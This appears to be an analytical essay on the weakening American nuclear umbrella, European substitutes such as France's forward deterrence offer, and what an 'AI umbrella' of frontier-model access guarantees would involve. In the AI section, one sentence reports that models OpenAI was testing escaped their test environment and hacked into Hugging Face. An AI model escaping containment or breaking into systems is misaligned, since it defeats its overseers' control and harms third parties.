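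The umbrella seems least effective against lesser coercion. Khrushchev issued his ultimatum over Berlin despite the American commitment, and Chinese coast guard vessels have spent years patrolling around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons, because it hoped Britain would accept a quick conquest. Rivals can take such steps without much fear of nuclear war, because nobody expects one over a few patrol boats or a remote island. The umbrella may still limit what such pressure achieves. The West stayed in West Berlin, and Japan still administers the Senkakus.

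### What protection costs

American bases and bombs give an enemy a reason to strike the countries that host them. Van Hooft notes that fear of such strikes once led to calls within NATO to remove the bombs, but that this opposition largely disappeared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Poland has repeatedly asked to take part in nuclear sharing, although doing so would presumably make it a more important target. In Fuhrmann and Sechser's data, hosts suffered neither more nor fewer attacks than other countries. This finding is somewhat reassuring in ordinary times, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to Büchel or Aviano in a nuclear war.

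The umbrella may also lead the patron's rivals to improve their weapons. Van Hooft thinks American missile defences, including those in South Korea, Poland and Romania, are one reason China and Russia have developed new delivery systems. Many of those weapons are closer to the protected allies than to the United States.

Allies have been better able to avoid entrapment than they might have feared. Early this year the United States and Israel went to war with Iran without notifying America's allies. According to van Hooft, Washington then criticised the allies for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf and threatened to withdraw from NATO. Relying on the umbrella did not force them into the war, but staying out brought a threat of abandonment, so they faced both of Snyder's dangers at once.

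Protection might also make an ally reckless. Economists call it moral hazard when insurance encourages people to take risks. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson applies the term to an ally that becomes more belligerent because its patron has promised to support it in a conflict. He expects patrons to worry about this when they decide what to promise.

In 1964, Turkey was preparing to invade Cyprus while under NATO's protection. The United States threatened to suspend economic aid, and Turkey held back, though it invaded ten years later. According to Fearon, the 1964 case was the only robust deterrence success that Lebow and Stein found in about ninety years of crises, and it involved a patron deterring its own ally.

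Protected allies can cause trouble for their patrons, as Turkey and Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan did, but we can't judge how often this happens from two cases chosen because it did. Turkey might have quarrelled over Cyprus even without NATO. West Germany had a stronger motive than most allies to be reckless, since half of its old capital and millions of Germans were on the other side of the border. It never tried to recover them by force, probably because any war would have started on its own territory.

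## What could replace the American umbrella?

American officials still tell their allies that the umbrella covers them. But the Trump administration has left that promise out of the documents where earlier administrations made it, and several governments are now looking for ways to supplement the umbrella, or to replace it if it fails.

### What Washington has written and said

The 2025 National Security Strategy does not mention extended nuclear deterrence or the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon wrote that allies outside the Indo-Pacific would be mainly responsible for defending themselves and promised them only "critical but more limited support", as quoted by DW. Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) found no mention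 of extended deterrence in that document either, although every administration since the Second World War had endorsed it. Van Hooft's more confident reading may rest on a speech by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, which his footnote also cites.

The speech is clearer than the strategy. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, prepared for a meeting of NATO's defence ministers in February, Colby wrote: "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent." His prepared text for a briefing to NATO's council later in the year, on a review of American forces in Europe, did not mention nuclear weapons. The review is about troops and bases, so the omission may mean little. The administration has not published a Nuclear Posture Review, although every previous administration since 1994 had done so.

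Colby's plan is for Europe to provide most of the conventional defence while the United States continues to provide the nuclear deterrent. Wallander (2026), a Pentagon official under Biden, calls this a dangerous bet in the Foreign Affairs article *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence*. She thinks a nuclear guarantee cannot replace American forces in Europe. If the United States waited to see whether the Europeans could repel a Russian attack, and they could not, it might soon be close to nuclear war. A president would then have to decide about nuclear weapons without having first committed many Americans to the fight, and Schelling thought the promise was believable in large part because of such commitments.

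### Broken or bent

Lind and Press, of Dartmouth College, believe the promise is losing its basis. The Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarises their June article, "The Broken Nuclear Umbrella", which warns that vulnerable countries may rush to build arsenals if Washington does not reform its strategy. They argue that the stakes in the Cold War were high enough to make a threat to fight a nuclear war for an ally just about plausible. But they see today's Russia as more concerned with its western borders than with the global balance of power, and North Korea's Kim Jong Un as more interested in keeping his regime than in conquering the South.

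Meanwhile, the danger to Americans is growing. According to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, Lind and Press estimate that North Korea has 50 to 90 warheads and expect it to be able to hit American cities soon. The United States would therefore gain less and risk more than it once did by keeping its promise.

This does not quite prove that the promise no longer deters. In the earlier example, a patron that valued its ally at 50 would accept up to a 5% risk of a war in which it would lose 1,000. If the ally's value fell to 20, the patron would accept only 2%, but an attacker that valued its prize at 10 would still back down first, at 1%. Lind and Press need to show that the enemy now cares more than the United States does. That is plausible for a small piece of Estonia, but harder to believe for all of South Korea, where tens of thousands of Americans live.

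The Cipher Brief's contributor, whose article carries a US Naval War College disclaimer, accepts that the omissions are a break with the past but thinks the umbrella is only damaged. Neither strategy renounces the umbrella. About 100 American bombs remain in Europe, with no plan to remove them, and American officials still take part in the Nuclear Planning Group. These facts show that Washington has not withdrawn its promise, but they don't resolve Lind and Press's doubt that a president would keep it in a war. The contributor also warns that every new arsenal would bring another launch authority and more opportunities for accidents. Those risks give the United States a good reason to keep its promise, but they aren't evidence that it would.

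Healey thought that even a slim chance of American retaliation would hold Moscow back, while the allies would want something close to certainty. If he was right, both sides may have a point, because the American promise could still deter Moscow without reassuring Warsaw.

AFP's *European debate over nuclear weapons gains pace* (2026) lists five options that a group of experts considered for the Munich Security Conference in February: keep relying on the Americans, give the French and British arsenals a larger role, build a joint European arsenal, let more countries build their own, or strengthen conventional forces. The experts liked none of them, but thought that relying on the United States was still the most credible in the short term. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that nobody in Europe was arguing for a replacement.

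A joint European arsenal would face the Multilateral Force's old problem of who could order its use, and no government is building one. The other substitutes compare as follows.

| Substitute | Who decides | Forces | Main doubt | Legal position | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French guarantee | The French president | About 290 warheads, and rising | Would France risk Paris for Warsaw? | Allowed while France keeps control | Exercises have begun; more warheads will take longer |
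| British contribution | The British prime minister | About 225 warheads, on American-made missiles | Could Britain maintain the missiles without American help? | Allowed while Britain keeps control | Already in place |
| National arsenals | Each owner | None yet | Would an enemy attack before they were ready? | Banned by the NPT, and for Germany by a second treaty | Several years at least |
| Conventional forces | Each government, or NATO jointly | Missiles, drones, aircraft and troops | Could they deter a nuclear attack? | No general ban | Some now, many more within a few years |

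### The French offer

President Emmanuel Macron presented the French offer on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the Breton base of France's nuclear missile submarines. In his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), he said he wanted France to think about deterrence across the depth of the European continent, and he called the new approach *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. He promised to introduce it gradually and with full respect for French sovereignty, according to an article reproduced by ICAN France (2026), which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

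Macron also announced an increase in France's warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). France now has about 290, according to a SIPRI estimate cited in To Vima's *Macron orders nuclear warhead increase, launches EU deterrence plan* (2026). *More warheads, less transparency* (Barone, 2026) reports that France will stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how many warheads it adds.

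*Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, lists seven partners that may take part in French nuclear exercises: Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Italy is not among them. Aircraft from France's nuclear forces may also fly over the partners' territory or deploy there temporarily. Norway also intends to come under the French umbrella, according to a headline in the Romanian outlet Digi24.

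None of the partners gets a key, a veto or a permanent store of French bombs. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the offer as a way to give them a greater stake in deterrence while France keeps command and control. The French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons, and France would decide what counts as its vital interests. Countries that host American bombs can refuse to let their own pilots fly the mission, so in this respect the French partners have less control than Italy has at Ghedi.

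This also makes the French offer easier to defend legally. Pilots from partner countries would not carry French weapons, so France would not have to explain when a transfer of control takes place. The Two Plus Four Treaty would still keep any French nuclear weapons out of eastern Germany.

Germany has gone furthest. *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (Macron and Merz, 2026), issued on the day of the speech, announced a nuclear steering group in which senior officials would discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. The two leaders said the arrangement would "add to, not substitute for" NATO's deterrence, according to *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (Höller, 2026). The Pentagon does not seem to object. Colby called a "greater European complexion" to NATO's nuclear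 deterrence perfectly appropriate.

By July the French and German air forces had held a first joint exercise. Two nuclear-capable French Rafales practised mid-air refuelling with two German Eurofighters, according to *Germany and France launch nuclear cooperation* (2026). The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) met on 17 July at Nörvenich, in western Germany, and agreed to deepen defence cooperation in six areas. That day Chancellor Friedrich Merz said German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. Arms Control Today's *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* (2026) cites a Politico report that this would be Poker, France's main nuclear exercise.

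These steps are modest, and two refuelled Eurofighters will not deter Russia. But the steps do teach German officers something about how French nuclear operations work, which they would need to know if the arrangement became more serious. The steering group's immediate aim is also fairly limited. Reuters' *France, Germany move closer on joint nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes it as improving Europe's ability to manage a crisis before it becomes nuclear.

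### Would France do it?

De Gaulle told Kennedy that a country would use nuclear weapons only to defend its own territory, and France has to overcome the same doubt about its own offer. Macron can reply that a Russian army in Poland would threaten France much sooner than the United States. Deploying French aircraft and crews in Poland would also make it harder for a French president to stay out of a war. But the president would still have to risk a nuclear attack on Paris, and has far fewer ways to raise that risk gradually than an American president.

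French doctrine allows for a single limited nuclear strike as a final warning, followed by a much larger attack if the enemy does not stop. This may work well against an invader approaching the Rhine, but if Russia seized an Estonian town, a French president who wanted to respond with nuclear weapons would have to choose between one warning shot and something close to national suicide. Critics of Dulles's policy of massive retaliation made much the same complaint in the 1950s. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that France's present doctrine and forces are suited to protecting other countries. He also cites a more favourable argument, that French aircraft would be harder to destroy on the ground if they were dispersed among the partner countries.

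The offer may also depend on who is president. Macron is near the end of his term, and the Associated Press reported in The Journal (2026) that he and Merz wanted to secure their progress before a successor who may care less about European cooperation takes over. The two countries' record is not very reassuring, since their $100 billion joint fighter project collapsed in June. Still, Fayet (2026) thinks the policy could last. She finds in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that the speech preserved a relative consensus in French politics, despite strong criticism beforehand. But Macron announced the policy without a parliamentary debate, and a successor could presumably drop it the same way.

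### The British contribution

British nuclear weapons already protect the rest of NATO, as Prime Minister Keir Starmer reminded the Munich conference. According to Kamp's *For Germany, the plot thickens toward a US-optional nuclear deterrent* (2026), the Northwood Declaration, which Britain and France signed in July 2025, raised the possibility of coordinating their nuclear forces for the first time. The two countries had been holding nuclear talks since 2010. Because both are nuclear powers, they can compare doctrine, exchange secret data and coordinate targets in ways neither can with Germany. Britain's talks with Germany, under an October 2024 agreement, are still rudimentary.

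The declaration doesn't merge the two arsenals. The British prime minister and the French president would each still decide alone.

Britain's weakness as a substitute is its dependence on the United States for missiles. It builds its own warheads and submarines, but its Trident missiles come from a stock shared with the US Navy, which the Americans maintain in Georgia. A prime minister could fire the missiles already at sea without asking Washington. If the Americans ended the arrangement, Britain could probably keep its force going for a while, but it would eventually need a new missile. The new British F-35As will not help, since they will carry American bombs that only an American president can release. Britain is therefore a much better backup if an American president hesitates in a crisis than if one ends the alliance.

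Kamp expects the European talks to widen, and the result could resemble NATO's Nuclear Planning Group if Britain joined the French initiative. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that the French plan will help only if Paris coordinates it carefully with NATO. Otherwise the allies could send mixed signals, quarrel over bases and add to doubts about the American umbrella.

### Hundreds of warheads against thousands

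Most outside estimates put Russia's military stockpile at somewhat more than 4,000 warheads, against roughly 515 for France and Britain together, a ratio of about eight to one. French strategists have never thought they needed to match Moscow, because they plan to deter by punishment, and beyond a certain point more punishment makes little difference. A French submarine carries 16 missiles. If each missile carried four warheads and a third of the warheads were lost to faults or defences, about 43 would arrive, which is more than the number of Russian cities with over half a million people.

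The arithmetic behind Healey's five per cent supports the same conclusion. An attacker that would gain 1 without retaliation and lose 19 with it holds back if it sees more than a 5% chance of retaliation. If a smaller arsenal could do only half the damage, the loss would be 9.5 and the threshold would rise to about 9.5%. A smaller arsenal can therefore still deter, but the promise to use it must be more believable. If Moscow put the chance of French retaliation at only 2%, doubling the damage from 19 to 38 would lower the threshold only to about 2.6%, and Moscow would still attack.

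The size of a nuclear arsenal matters more when a country protects others. The United States can fire a few weapons and keep thousands in reserve, and it can aim at Russian missiles to limit the damage to itself. France can do very little of either. An arsenal as large as Russia's may therefore be useful for defending Lithuania, even if France doesn't need one to defend itself.

The number of independent decision-makers may matter as much as the number of warheads. Suppose Moscow sees a 50% chance that the American president would retaliate for an attack on Poland, and a 20% chance each for the French president and the British prime minister. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one of them retaliates is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 68%. Under the Multilateral Force, each added participant would have lowered the chance of retaliation, because any of them could have stopped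 the rest from firing. In practice the three leaders would influence one another, so the gain would be smaller. Each extra decision-maker also adds to the risk of a nuclear war that the allies do not want.

Lind and Press propose building on this by moving NATO's nuclear sharing from "one key" to "three keys." Britain and France would each contribute a few dozen warheads, which they would keep in peacetime and could hand to allies in a crisis. An American president could then no longer block the whole arrangement. But the plan would revive the NPT dispute over wartime transfers, with three donors instead of one, and France has offered nothing like this.

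### National arsenals

The surest way for a country to avoid depending on another country's president is to build its own nuclear weapons. Politicians in Poland, Sweden and Germany now discuss doing this, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, has raised it in public, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno's summary of a Foreign Affairs article by Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO. Daalder thinks national programmes would take years, weaken the NPT and possibly start an arms race. He would prefer a new nuclear bargain between the United States and Europe that gives Europeans a larger role.

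Germany faces the tightest legal limits on building nuclear weapons, because the Two Plus Four Treaty, unlike the NPT, has no exit clause. Poland has no such treaty, but Lind and Press point out that it lacks the nuclear material to build an arsenal quickly.

South Korea is a stronger candidate, and Lind and Press think the danger is greatest there. The country already has submarines that can launch ballistic missiles, modern aircraft and mobile missile launchers, so it needs only the warheads. Washington has also agreed to support South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, which Lind and Press take as an indirect sign that Seoul is moving towards a bomb. The evidence is weak because such submarines can carry conventional weapons, and the plan is to fuel them with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb.

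The new defence strategy gives South Koreans some reason to worry. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* finds that the Pentagon treats North Korea as a threat mainly to South Korea and Japan, and is most concerned about missiles that can reach the United States. West Germans feared a similar separation of American and allied security in the 1970s.

Lind and Press say Seoul could either host American weapons under an arrangement like NATO's or leave the NPT and build its own. Van Hooft reports that South Korean leaders have already asked Washington to explore the first option and asked NATO countries how their procedures work. Japan is still debating whether American nuclear weapons may even enter its ports in an emergency.

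If South Korea built its own nuclear arsenal, the most dangerous time would be before it was finished. For example, if there were a 3% chance each year that North Korea would attack to stop the programme, the chance of an attack would be about 14% over five years and about 26% over ten. The United States and Israel went to war this year with Iran, which had no bomb, and that could affect how neighbours respond to a new nuclear state. Lind and Press therefore want the United States to help protect South Korea while it builds the arsenal instead of trying to stop it.

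But this relies on the same American promise that they consider broken. They could answer that Washington would find it easier to protect an ally for a few years than forever, and that conventional forces might be enough. They may be right, but the help would have to be most reliable just when the United States was preparing to leave. Van Hooft doubts that many states will rush to build a bomb, since they would struggle to hide it. He expects more of them to make technical preparations that would let them build one faster if they changed their minds.

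### Conventional forces

Most allies are already buying more conventional missiles, and no treaty bars Germany or Japan from using them in self-defense. Van Hooft regards the spread of accurate long-range conventional weapons as the most concrete result of doubts about the umbrella. These weapons can help stop an invasion or punish the invader by destroying headquarters, refineries or air bases far behind the front. Wallander thinks Moscow fears long-range precision strikes most, although she means American strikes and does not believe the Europeans can yet replace them.

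Some analysts want to aim such weapons at an enemy's nuclear forces. *A hole in the nuclear umbrella* (Desmaele and Cooper, 2026) examines this idea, called conventional counterforce, as a way to rethink European deterrence. Ukraine has shown that it is at least possible. In June 2025 its agents hid short-range drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by Ukraine's own assessment, destroyed at least ten strategic bombers (Digi24, based on Foreign Affairs). Moscow had long insisted that an attack on its nuclear forces might bring a nuclear response, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

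The same article uses the raid, along with Iranian attacks on Israel and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, to argue that nuclear deterrence does not work. This goes too far, because nobody tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state in any of these cases. They do show that a bomb will not stop drones and missiles, so a country that acquired one would still need air defences and an army.

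Conventional forces are far less destructive than nuclear weapons. A large cruise missile carries about half a tonne of explosive. A fairly small nuclear weapon of 5 kilotons has the power of 5,000 tonnes, so matching it would take about 10,000 missiles, and few European countries have even a thousand. Conventional missiles may also make a crisis more dangerous. Van Hooft notes that many use the same launchers and command networks as nuclear weapons, so an enemy could mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

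A stronger European army would still make it less likely that any president had to consider using nuclear weapons, because Russia would have less hope of a quick victory in the Baltic states. But if Russia began to lose a war there and threatened a nuclear strike to end it, the Europeans would need a government with nuclear weapons to threaten Russia in return.

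## What would an umbrella for advanced AI protect or provide?

Germany, Japan and Italy could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, whereas they rely on American AI largely because they have not managed to match it. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) predicts that the next big advance in AI's hacking ability will come from one of those two countries, and says there is an argument for other countries to seek "protection" through close access to their technology. In June, after the American government temporarily barred foreigners from using two leading models, the South Korean news agency Newspim described a shift from the nuclear umbrella to an "AI umbrella".

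The phrase could refer to at least four arrangements, and only one of them works much like the nuclear umbrella.

| What the patron does | What the ally relies on | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the ally with its own AI | The patron's willingness to act in a crisis | The nuclear umbrella |
| Lets the ally use its models | Uninterrupted access | Reactors and fuel for civilian use |
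| Shares profits or other benefits | Regular payments or aid | International help with nuclear medicine, farming and power |
| Shares decisions about its AI systems | A vote, a veto or a seat in discussions | The Nuclear Planning Group and the Jupiter missiles' second key |

A patron that defends an ally with its AI could repair the ally's software, trace intruders or threaten to retaliate against them. The United States already does similar things for itself. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* reports that the National Security Agency carries out cyberattacks with Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and that the government also uses it to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The ally would not need to run the model, just as Japan does not need to own nuclear weapons. But the ally could not be sure that the patron would risk a counterattack on its own networks. The patron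 would risk far less than it would in a nuclear war, so its promise should be easier to believe, but its threat to retaliate would also be less frightening.

An AI access guarantee is a patron's promise that an ally can keep using the patron's frontier AI. On 2 June, for example, Anthropic gave NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026, *Access is Not Safety*). European staff could then look for flaws in their own software before an attacker found them.

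A patron could also keep its models at home and send its allies money or medicines developed with AI. The money might pay for a hospital or a power station, but neither form of aid would give the ally a new way to defend its networks.

Sharing decisions would give allies some influence over how companies train AI systems, who oversees them and how fast development goes. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that access alone gives a country no say in any of this. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A European government with guaranteed access to those models still could not have prevented it.

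### Atoms for Peace

An ally under the nuclear umbrella benefits from nuclear weapons without possessing or using them. With an AI access guarantee, the ally uses the technology every day and has to protect itself. Such a guarantee is closer to how the United States spread civilian nuclear technology.

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear nations give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which could pass them on to other countries for peaceful use, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The agency was to help with farming and medicine, and to supply "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world", as quoted in Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but never became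 a large bank of nuclear material. Countries mostly arranged nuclear cooperation directly with each other, and within about three years of the speech the United States had negotiated agreements with 39 of them.

Article IV of the NPT later committed members to such cooperation, but it doesn't oblige any particular supplier to keep selling to any particular customer. Suppliers had good reason to be careful, because India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software presents a similar problem, since its user can repair the flaws or exploit them.

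Access to AI is easier to cut off than nuclear power. A reactor usually runs for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, so a country that loses its supplier has time to find another. Most frontier models run on computers controlled by the company that provides them, so foreign users can lose access within minutes. An ally with an access guarantee is therefore more exposed to a cutoff than a country with an imported reactor, unless the ally has its own copy of the model.

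Arms sales are another useful precedent when the ally wants the model for its own defence. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* notes that the United States kept its F-22 fighter for itself and sold its allies the F-35. Washington could similarly keep the best model and offer its allies a slightly weaker one. But an ally keeps its F-35s in its own hangars and could fly them for at least a while after a quarrel with Washington.

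### How AI differs from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy think the technologies are too different for it to be useful. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz replies that a comparison can provide concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This seems right for concepts such as credibility, which depends more on promises than on physics. Her argument gives weaker support for copying nuclear institutions, and most of the works she reviewed that discuss an atomic energy agency for AI stress that the model has serious limits.

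A nuclear weapon can only deter or destroy, but the same AI model can write software, help design a drug or attack a bank. Once German companies have built their work around American AI, losing it might disrupt their factories the next morning, while losing the American nuclear umbrella would not. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, asks in Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* whether a country's factories would still run if America cut it off.

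It is also fairly clear when a state has become a nuclear power. In 1949 American weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet test, though some senior officials refused to believe the result, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. AI has improved steadily, with no equivalent of a first test, so an ally with last year's model has much of what the patron has. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the use. A slightly older model may be fine for translating contracts, but The Straits Times warns that an attacker with version 5 could defeat a defender with version 4 by finding just one more flaw.

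Because AI models keep improving, a patron could also honor the wording of an access guarantee while giving the ally less, by delaying new models or limiting how much the ally may use them. The ally might not notice. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that allies will not adopt a model if its developer can silently reduce its performance. An AI guarantee would need more precise terms than a nuclear one, since even an old warhead would destroy a city.

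Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier AI models belong to private companies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, but the heads of a few companies decide whether to release a powerful model. An access guarantee would therefore depend on both the company and the government, and either could break it, a defect it would share with the vetoes in the Multilateral Force. If there were a 5% chance each year that the company withdrew the model and an independent 10% chance that the government forbade its use, the ally would have an 86% chance of keeping access for one year (0.95 × 0.9), but only about a 46% chance of keeping it for five.

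AI is much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with those weights and enough chips can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. The history of cryptography may be more relevant. The United States blocked exports of modern cryptography in the 1970s, but the methods eventually became public. If good open models remain available, an ally could have what Lawfare calls "AI latency", the ability to quickly produce a good-enough substitute if it loses access to frontier models.

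The same ease of copying makes it hard to check whether a country has kept a promise not to build dangerous AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but AI chips emit no radiation and software is easy to hide. One author in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker, thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on the hardware. That is plausible for now because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It may become less plausible as algorithms improve, because *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that more of the existing hardware will then be powerful enough for dangerous work.

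### A promise that is cheap to break

A nuclear guarantee requires the patron to act when an enemy attacks its ally, while a guarantee of access to AI only requires it to leave the ally's accounts working. Keeping the access guarantee puts no American city at risk and usually earns American companies money, so de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would risk New York to defend Paris has little bearing on it.

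The patron can also break the guarantee easily. The order in June was a letter from the commerce secretary to Anthropic, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ally can test the promise every day, but years of reliable access may be poor evidence of what the patron would do if it had a strong reason to stop. An access guarantee is mainly meant to reassure the ally, so the patron probably needs something closer to Healey's ninety-five per cent credibility than to his five.

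A simple model shows when a selfish patron would keep its word. Suppose that cutting off the ally gives the patron a one-time gain of g, but the ally never trusts it again, so the patron loses v in every later period. The patron cares less about later losses, so it multiplies each one by d, a number between 0 and 1, for every period it has to wait. Its total loss is dv + d²v + d³v + …, which equals dv/(1 − d). The patron keeps its word as long as g is no greater than this total.

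If v is 1 and d is 0.9, the limit is 9. The patron would keep its promise if breaking it brought a gain of 5, but would break it for a gain of 12. The limit changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Situation | v | d | Largest gain the patron would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| The ally's business is worth twice as much | 2 | 0.9 | 18 |
| The government thinks mostly about the next year or two | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
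| The ally returns after three periods | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The case in which the ally returns is the most worrying for countries without an alternative, because they would have to come back. The patron would then lose only three periods of business, and even a gain of 5 would be enough to make it break its promise. An ally is therefore safer if it could leave for good, even though it would rather stay.

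The gain g could rise if the patron feared that a model would help foreign hackers, or wanted a concession in a trade dispute. Newspim suggests that Washington could tie access to cooperation on chips, data or China policy. A shortage of computing power at home would also tempt Washington to serve Americans first. The gain would probably grow as models become more capable, since a patron has more to fear from sharing a dangerous model and more to win by withholding it.

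Foreign customers raise v. Anthropic says 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to The Straits Times. Substitutes also raise v, because they let customers leave for good. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Anthropic's other leading model, Fable 5, can, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Allies may also have land and electricity that American companies need. The Carnegie Endowment finds that limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are making it harder to build data centres in the United States. But a shortage there would also raise g, so it could hurt allies or help them.

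The formula assumes that whoever decides to cut access also bears the loss, which is often untrue. A president gets political credit for acting against a threat, while a company loses the foreign revenue. The formula also assumes that the patron considers its allies. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the June decision was about domestic cybersecurity and that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, even a very large v would not have changed the decision.

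A patron might eventually become so powerful that it no longer needs its allies' business or trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the claim that sole possession of very advanced AI could give its holder a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely. In that case v would fall to almost nothing, and the patron could break its promise for even a tiny gain. The claim is speculative, and nuclear-armed rivals might prevent such dominance, but it is still a reason for allies to be cautious about giving up anything permanent in return for access.

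### What would allies give in return?

As with the bomb, the United States could ask its allies for restraint in return, but few of them have much AI development to give up. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. An Italian promise not to train a frontier model would be worth much less than West Germany's promise not to build a bomb, which was valuable because West Germany might have built one. Allies would have more to offer if they first pooled their computers and researchers, and then agreed to stop developing frontier models.

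Some countries have more bargaining power because they help make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print advanced AI chips, while Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain supply other key equipment, materials or designs. The Gulf states offer money and sites for data centres, and want military protection in return. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* says the argument that investment will bring protection is untested.

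*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known proposal for a wider bargain. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, bases it loosely on Eisenhower's speech and the NPT. Members would regulate frontier AI within their borders to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members that would otherwise miss out. Members would also stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement, mainly by denying them advanced chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate countries for accepting the rules.

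Benefits could include cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power or cash. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise finds that such benefits could attract states that are not at the frontier. But O'Keefe warns that a country could collect chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but remain safe if it defects.

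It is hard to see how a benefit could remove the need for trust on both sides. The recipient has to trust the patron not to take the benefit back, unless the patron has no way to do so, in which case the patron has to trust the recipient. Cash already paid is a partial exception, since the recipient can keep it without becoming much more dangerous, but cash does not replace a model that defends a power grid.

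Rivals may also object to a plan that preserves the American lead. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it suspected the plan would cement American dominance. Beijing would have a similar suspicion about Chips for Peace. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership with allies that would exclude adversaries because of the risk of espionage.

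### Sharing benefits or sharing power

Benefit-sharing gives an ally something valuable but leaves control mostly unchanged, while power-sharing gives it a capability or a right that the patron cannot easily override. The two can overlap, because a very large, irreversible payment also makes the recipient more powerful. However, an ally that gives up its own AI may need more than benefits.

Suppose an ally could build a mediocre model worth 4 units a year after costs. If it agreed not to, it would get the patron's better model, worth 10 a year while access lasts. If the ally uses the model only to make money, it should accept whenever the chance of access is above 40%, because 10 × 0.4 is 4. Now suppose it uses the model to defend its networks, and losing access would do 20 units of damage. If the chance of access is p, the bargain is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 4 only if p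 is above 80%. A revocable benefit may therefore be enough for an ally that uses the model for commerce, but one that depends on it for security has good reason to ask for some control.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how states might share that control by fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can check or enforce agreed rules. A leading state could then put its model on an ally's machines. The ally could use the model privately but not copy or alter it, and the leading state could not take it back. This would come close to solving O'Keefe's problem if the hardware worked and both sides trusted it, but nobody has shown that the hardware would hold up against a determined government.

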